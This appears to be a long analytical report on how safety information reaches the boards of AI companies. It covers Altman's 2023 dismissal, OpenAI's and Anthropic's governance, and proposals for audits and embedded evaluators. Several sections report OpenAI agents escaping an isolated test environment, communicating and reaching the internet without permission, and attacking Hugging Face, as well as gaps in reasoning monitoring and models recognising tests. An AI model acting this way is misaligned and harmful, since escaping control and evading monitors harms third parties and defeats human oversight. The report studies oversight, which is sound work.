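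Directors also need to know an executive's interests so they can correct for bias in what else he tells them. At the trial, Musk's lawyers raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman holds a stake, including the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Such dealings can create a conflict of interest, but they do not prove that Altman hid the stakes from the board.

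### Accounts of safety

Toner also said in the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions". She said this meant the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. If most of what they knew about the processes came through Altman, they were relying on a restricted channel, but Toner alleged that some of the information he gave them was also inaccurate.

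Her sworn testimony suggests that even honest reports would have left plenty of doubt. In remarks reported by Lopatto (2026), she compared making AI models to alchemy and said that the methods of OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal came when Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had assessed it.

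Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, gave an account that differed from Altman's, according to Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati said no.

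*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him about statements by Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

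Murati's accusation concerns what Altman told her and does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a safety review. Sutskever raised the same incident with the outside directors, but testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board cannot accept a model being released without a safety review and someone falsely claiming that none was necessary, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove both facts, so his opinion is not evidence of either.

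If a false statement did keep the model from the safety board, it excluded an adviser, because the safety board could not warn anyone about a model it had not reviewed. The outside directors could have spotted the gap from a reliable list of the models the safety board had reviewed.

### The memo

In the autumn of 2023, the outside directors gained an independent source of information. Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever approaching her with his concerns. After he had spoken to all three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

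Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, in an email designed to disappear, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a friendly board may hear more from the chief executive, but these directors heard more from Sutskever, his subordinate, once the board became less friendly.

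Altman did not control this channel, but the information in it had passed through other people. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. Murati had heard one claim, about Altman's previous job, from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He also did not ask Kwon about the safety review or Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's past. He said he had fully believed Murati but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

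Two people telling the same story provide weaker evidence if one heard it from the other. Suppose a company's directors think an executive is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a colleague is three times as likely to complain if he is dishonest. One complaint raises the probability of dishonesty to 75 per cent, and a second, independent complaint raises it to 90 per cent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 75 per cent.

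Sutskever had some evidence of his own because, he testified, Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors also had first-hand knowledge of some events. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman misrepresented McCauley's position to another director by saying that she wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. McCauley knew what she had wanted, so the directors could check Altman's claim by asking her. Sutskever did testify that he had discussed removing Toner with Altman and had supported it at one point.

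The directors mainly heard Sutskever's case for dismissing Altman. Murati had supplied most of Sutskever's material, but she wanted Altman to stay and later pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to Peters, she described her criticism as "completely management related", so she was not claiming that OpenAI's products were unsafe. The directors might have drawn a milder conclusion if she had presented the evidence herself. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, they had an advocate for dismissal but had not let Altman or anyone else argue against it.

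The directors could have interviewed more people, but each interview might have alerted Altman. Sutskever's memo referred to at least six colleagues who might have been able to confirm or correct parts of it. If each interview had a 10 per cent chance of alerting Altman, six would have had a 47 per cent chance. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had to surprise him because he would otherwise do everything in his power to stop them. Sutskever testified that speaking to these colleagues had not occurred to him, so secrecy was not his reason for leaving his claims unchecked.

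| Matter | Main source | Response from Altman or OpenAI | What it was, if the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Toner and Zilis, under oath | Altman says he discussed release plans with the board | Filtering |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Toner, in a podcast | A temporary arrangement with no financial interest for Altman | Filtering |
| Descriptions of safety processes | Toner, in a podcast | Altman denies being dishonest | A restricted channel and false statements |
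| Safety review of a model | Murati, under oath | Altman denies being dishonest | Exclusion of an adviser, if the model escaped review |
| McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley's testimony | Altman denies being dishonest | None of these, but a false statement |

### The outside review and the later board

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024 but published only a summary (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

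WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns.

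These findings are strong evidence that the directors did not dismiss Altman over the discovery of a dangerous model. They are compatible with McCauley's and Toner's complaint that they could not rely on what he told them. A board that distrusts its main source of information cannot oversee safety well, even if it has no reason to think any particular product is unsafe. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but the published summary does not establish whether they were right.

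The later board thought much better of Altman. According to The Hindu, its members wrote in May 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact. This gave them more chances to catch a discrepancy than the earlier directors had. But they were describing a different period, and he may have been more open with directors who supported him. Directors who see only what an executive shows them may also find him forthcoming when he is not, because they do not know what he has left out.

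### Why the directors could not keep control

The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but whether the dismissal lasted depended on people they did not directly control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding his return. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said more than 95 per cent of staff asked for it. Sutskever also signed, and later said he did so to save the company from destruction.

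The directors needed to know how staff and investors would react to Altman's removal, as well as what his record was. They could not find out how people would react because they were keeping their inquiry secret to protect it. WilmerHale found that they did not expect the removal to destabilise the company. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

In a variation on the release example, suppose that replacing an untrustworthy chief executive is worth +1 to a board if the staff stay and −4 if most of them leave. The directors should dismiss him only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that the staff will stay. More evidence against him does not make them surer of this unless the staff see it too.

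OpenAI's directors did not show staff their evidence, perhaps to protect Sutskever and Murati or to avoid a legal dispute. Employees who heard only that Altman had lacked candour could suspect that the directors had no strong evidence, as a sceptical board might suspect of a management that stayed silent. Murati, whom the directors had appointed interim chief executive, asked them for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would collapse, and without a better explanation she had little to tell colleagues who were thinking of leaving.

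The directors also disagreed about whether they could accept OpenAI's collapse. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought this was conceivable in extreme circumstances but definitely wrong at the time. A board can resist a threat of mass resignation if its members are prepared to let the company collapse, but at least one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman was not.

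The directors also had no permanent replacement for Altman ready. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. Of the three outside directors who had received his memo, only D'Angelo remained on the board after Altman's return.

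## How does safety information reach AI company boards now?

In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors knew little more than what management told them and what one worried colleague sent them. Since then, OpenAI has given a committee of directors the power to stop a release, and Anthropic has let an independent trust choose most of its board. Both companies have published a good deal about who can make decisions, but much less about what information those people receive.

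### From a test result to OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

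When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, it said the advisory group would send its reports to management and the board at the same time. Under the April 2025 version, the committee can observe the process and require reports from management. This power is weaker than receiving a copy automatically, because directors have to know there is something to ask for. Directors had the same difficulty with Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund.

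In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. As part of that change, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. The committee can now require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

This last power, to refuse a model with passing scores, leaves management unsure of the committee's standard. That makes it harder for management to design a test that a model can only just pass. The same uncertainty helped the board in the earlier persuasion example.

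Releases still go ahead unless the committee acts, which works better for some kinds of release than for others. A committee might have time to examine only half of the models in the release example, but learn the truth about each one it examines.

| What happens to models the committee does not examine | Payoff, routine release | Payoff, novel release |
|---|---|---|
| Management releases them | 0.70 | −0.20 |
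| The company holds them back | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The power to halt a release is enough for routine updates, but a busy committee oversees novel models better if every release requires its approval.

### Directors on one board or both

The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company, and it owns 26 per cent of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they hear whatever management tells that board. Serving on both boards may also make them keener on releases. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

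Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Under the memorandum, he can attend the commercial board's meetings as an observer. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, also observes the commercial board without a vote. Both can therefore hear what the commercial board's directors hear without sharing their responsibility for the business. But observers get the briefings that management prepared for the board, so their seats don't give them an independent source of information.

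Christiano is unusually well qualified to oversee an AI company. He helped develop a standard method of training AI models while working at OpenAI, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten the people who build them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

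In Gregor and Michaeli's model, a director who is this hard to satisfy gets better reports. Christiano's expertise should strengthen the effect because he needs less time to investigate a weak report. In Adams and Ferreira's model, however, a chief executive may confide less in a director who is likely to overrule him. Management still has a strong reason to answer questions from a committee that can halt its releases, but Christiano is only one member and may not be able to persuade the others.

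### The employees' warnings about monitoring

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives about the testing months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

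Reporters saw the messages, so it is hard to doubt that the employees raised the issue. The claim that nothing followed rests on the word of these employees, who are anonymous. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

There is no public evidence that the warnings reached a director. The Preparedness Framework may not have helped much, because its reports cover the risks of particular models, and the employees' complaints were about how the company ran its tests. Even if Altman was completely frank with the directors, he may not have known enough to tell them about the complaints. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman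 was not closely involved.

The warnings mattered because directors cannot interpret a lack of alarms without knowing what the company monitors. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. Suppose directors believe there is a 10 per cent chance of serious misbehaviour in a test, and that monitors catch 90 per cent of it wherever they operate, with no false alarms.

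| Share of tests monitored | Chance of misbehaviour when nobody reports an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 10% |

Management could have truthfully told the board that the monitors had detected nothing in these tests, but the directors would have learned nothing from that report. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

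In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with each other and gaining internet access without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after related activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled the incident did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed. If OpenAI's account is right, a restricted channel inside the company failed to carry the information, and nobody had to hide it. Executives who lacked the information could not have passed it on to directors.

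The quarterly reports to directors that California requires might not have helped. The attack began about six and a half weeks after the team's observation, so a report filed in late May would have had only about an even chance of reaching the directors in time.

### When the directors learned of the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI says that its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, and that it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters to an overseer because a company that finds its own failures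 needs less outside checking than one that hears about them from its victims.

The first public sign that directors were involved came on 24 July, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing OpenAI's review. The committee therefore knew about the incident within four days of staff making the connection. OpenAI has not said when it first told the directors, or whether they already knew about the team's observation in May or the security incident of 5 July.

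OpenAI has since announced clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company announced no similar deadline for telling the committee.

California sued both OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.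 OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

It is not public how many of the 80 incidents the committee knew about. Even a count would have been useful, because a board that has seen 27 reports and knows there were 80 incidents can ask for the other 53. The list of completed tests in the earlier example allowed directors to notice a missing result in the same way.

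### Three dismissed researchers write to the board

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

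On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and to let staff discuss safety freely with outside researchers. They also warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

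OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond the matters in their letter. The company also said it agreed with the letter about monitoring, and in November it announced that four outside groups would carry out assessments inside the company.

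Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak said the company told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

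The directors are better placed to judge. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Any director who took part in those discussions knows whether this is true. The committee could also hear both sides by requesting the internal investigation file and interviewing the researchers. Nothing public shows whether it has done either.

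If the researchers had indeed been talking to directors, they were an informal, independent channel to the board, and OpenAI closed it by dismissing them, even if it had good grounds to do so. Their letter then became a public channel. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and Anthropic also withholds the designs of its models from METR. But the researchers had been warning colleagues that some new designs might make models harder to monitor, and an overseer would need the information OpenAI most wanted to protect in order to assess that warning. Directors can receive this information without making it public.

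Other employees cannot check either account, so the dismissals may discourage them even if OpenAI is entirely right. The earlier chain-of-command example assumed that the engineer who found a fault always spoke up. If fear keeps her quiet 40 per cent of the time, the share of bad news that reaches the board falls from 41 to 25 per cent, or from 70 to 42 per cent with an independent channel. For the board to approve a novel release because it has heard no bad news, she would have to speak up at least 89 per cent of the time, even with both channels open. An anonymous channel helps only if she believes it will protect her.

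### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. The law allows directors of such companies to put the public ahead of profit but, as Anthropic has pointed out, does not make them accountable to the public, so the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

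The trustees are one step further from the tests than the directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, under the powers described in the prospectus. It can only replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. That may be too slow if the trustees learn about a dangerous model a few days before its release. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, could halt a release itself.

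Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, staff prepared a report on what a new model could do, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to proceed. They had to give the report and their decision to the board and the trust before going ahead. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about that officer to a director.

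Under that arrangement, the overseers received the report automatically, but the people who sent it had already decided. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to centre on regular risk reports, which it writes itself. Reportedly, the trust can ask for an outside review of these reports, has a say in who does it, and receives regular safety briefings. As in Gregor and Michaeli's model, the option of a review may improve the reports even if the trustees seldom use it.

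The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they probably depend more than Christiano does on other people to explain a test. It is also unclear whether management has to bring them a risky release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions.

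Anthropic's seven founders could override the trust. They hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and effectively choose the other three directors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), they could also dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model.

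Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's shares, so a delay that lowered the share price could cost them money. Some of them also run the tests and write the reports the trustees rely on, so trustees who have no financial interest of their own still get their information from people who do. Those employees would not necessarily slant a report, and many joined the company because they worry about safety. The trustees might also need to win over the staff before a dispute, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

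### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

Google, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025 that focus on management's role. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response to a dangerous capability. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model or ask for more tests and safeguards. xAI's framework makes named staff responsible for particular risks. None of the three frameworks describes a regular way for test results to reach an independent director. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, according to The New York Times, so their directors have similar reasons to ask what management monitors.

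The table leaves out California's anonymous reporting route and the voluntary White House accord, which all five companies have signed.

| Company | Who prepares safety reports | Possible independent channels | Who can stop a release | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Outside assessors, if they can speak to directors without management's approval | The chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee | When directors learned of the Hugging Face attack, and which reports the committee receives without asking |
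| Anthropic | Its own staff | Outside reviewers of risk reports, and METR's staff inside the company | Management or the board; the trust only by replacing directors | Whether risky releases must go to the board, and what the trustees have seen |
| Google | Internal safety teams | None described in its framework | Management, after review by internal councils | Which test results reach the directors of its parent company, Alphabet |
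| Meta | Research and product teams | None described in its framework | A leadership team | Which test results reach the directors |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | None described in its framework | Management | Whether directors have any regular part in release decisions |

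## Which changes in reporting would help, and at what cost?

Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on their company's staff for most of what they know about safety tests. Other industries have tried several ways to reduce that dependence, and researchers have measured the effects of a few. AI companies have so far produced only proposals and some recent pilots.

### Settling tests and triggers in advance

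Managers who choose their tests after seeing some results can keep only the flattering ones. If they also decide case by case what to tell directors, they can persuade themselves that bad news is too minor to mention. Both become harder if the board approves the tests, the pass marks and the format of the results before testing begins. The board can also set triggers, which are events that staff must report even if they think them unimportant.

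The wording of a reporting trigger can affect whether directors learn of an incident. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents gain internet access without permission. A rule to report "serious incidents" would have relied on the judgement of leaders who missed the significance of related activity in July. Directors would have learned of the access in May under a rule to report any agent that reaches the internet without permission, provided that staff obeyed it.

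The best evidence for fixing tests in advance comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers in the 25 later trials had to name their main measure of success in a public register, and only 2 of those trials found a significant benefit. The comparison was not an experiment, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. For example, new drugs may have had less room to improve on existing care.

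Fixed rules also lock in any mistakes they contain. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI companies' early safety commitments as often vague and openly exploratory, and defended this as a way to learn quickly. A board could keep most of that benefit by revising the rules only between releases.

Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a fixed set of tests covers failures the company already knows about, and that newer models may recognise a test that looked realistic to older ones. In the release example, the imperfect test was worth 0.22 for a novel release when it passed 20 per cent of dangerous models, but it is worth nothing if it passes more than about 34 per cent. If it passes 40 per cent and the directors still assume 20 per cent, their expected payoff is −0.10.

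Advance approval also does little if management writes the plan and directors only sign it. In the earlier persuasion example, management committed in advance to the test that served it best and reported the result honestly, but the board gained nothing from it.

### An internal auditor who answers to the board

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI companies set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. Directors could then find out whether the safety process works without relying on the people who run it. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), internal auditors in finance typically have unrestricted access to the information, people and records they need.

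Later work adds practical detail. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house teams, outside contractors and a mixture of the two. The mixture combines employees' knowledge of the company with outside technical skill, which is scarce. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests an inspector general for a government project. Neither paper includes measurements from an AI company.

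Evidence from ordinary companies is mixed. At the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, the finance chief asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone a review of capital spending. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and her team uncovered a fraud of $3.8 billion. Matthew Ege reported in 2015 that companies with better internal audit had less misconduct by management, after he allowed for the quality of their boards and outside auditors. But well-run companies may invest more in internal audit.

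A direct line to the board can also lead auditors to understate risks. In an experiment by Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose (2010), experienced internal auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when reporting it to management. They therefore gave the committee lower estimates of the risk. To protect an auditor from the chief executive, the board would also need to set the auditor's pay and approve any dismissal.

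An auditor might help directors most by compiling the list of completed tests that was worth 0.2 per routine release in the earlier example. He doesn't need to be able to judge whether a model is dangerous to do this, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests were any good. An audit team that only confirms that staff filled in their forms would add cost and give directors false reassurance.

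### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outsiders used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has a stake in the argument because it wants this work. But the attack happened during internal testing, so the paper's basic point is hard to dispute.

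On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

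OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may talk to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
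| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily deter someone who fears reprisal. OpenAI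 replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

By early December, Apollo was complaining about the scope of the work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

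Some of the terms are better for directors than for the public. OpenAI can remove confidential material from Transluce's published report, but Transluce will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly, so the committee has an independent channel on this one subject. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and did not get. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees told Apollo, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

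Outsiders have already found things out under worse conditions. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), yet they established how many agents took part. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose work was often wrong or incomplete. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

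### If management picks, limits and rehires the evaluator

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

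Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when about 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories themselves cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. It also concerned smoke, which engineers know how to measure. Repeating a test of whether an AI model is deceptive would settle much less. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make such results informative outside the test setting.

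Management at an AI company can weaken an evaluation in any of the same ways. For example, choosing an honest evaluator who uses lenient methods has the same effect as designing a lenient test.

Limiting the scope can be just as effective. Suppose a dangerous model has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of four areas, and an evaluator finds every flaw in the areas it examines.

| Areas examined | Confidence in a novel model after a clean report | Payoff, novel release | Payoff, routine release |
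|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who is allowed to examine only one or two areas tells the board nothing that could change its decision about a novel release. Worse, directors who read "no problems found" without noticing the evaluation's limited scope may approve the release.

Management can influence evaluators without instructing them, because it decides whether to renew their contracts. If an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a contract, and a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, the report costs the evaluator $300,000 on average. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator may still want future access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, on terms the two have yet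 to settle.

Accenture has more to lose, since about 30,000 of its staff were to receive training on Anthropic's Claude models as part of a joint business group (Anthropic, 2025). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic says that evaluators should eventually be paid from pooled or government sources, which is close to the arrangement tested in Gujarat. Until then, a board committee could choose the evaluators, agree their scope and give them multi-year terms that management cannot end.

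### A safety lead who can see the directors alone

A company could give its head of safety the right to attend every board discussion of a release and to meet the directors without management present. The minutes would record each absence and the reason for it. This guards against the head of safety being quietly excluded, but it works only if they know what is going on and are willing to tell the directors.

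The night before NASA, the American space agency, launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets objected to launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA managers who heard the objections did not tell the officials who made the final decision. All seven astronauts died. After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported to the agency's top official.

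After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, investigators found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but had not challenged what they heard. The safety organisation also depended on the shuttle programme for much of its funding. Two accidents are too few to measure the effect of a rule, but they are a strong warning against assuming that it is enough for safety staff to attend meetings.

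Private meetings should take place on a fixed schedule, even when the safety lead has nothing to report. If he asks for one only when something is wrong, management will know from the request that he is complaining. Existing complaint systems are no substitute for these meetings. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes an anonymous line for employees, but the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations.

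The meetings take little of the directors' time, but they may strain relations between the safety lead and the chief executive. The chief executive could respond by moving the real discussion to an earlier, informal meeting, or by appointing someone unlikely to object. The board can counter the second response by requiring its own approval for the appointment, but it has no good way to prevent informal meetings.

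### Telling all the directors, with experts of their own

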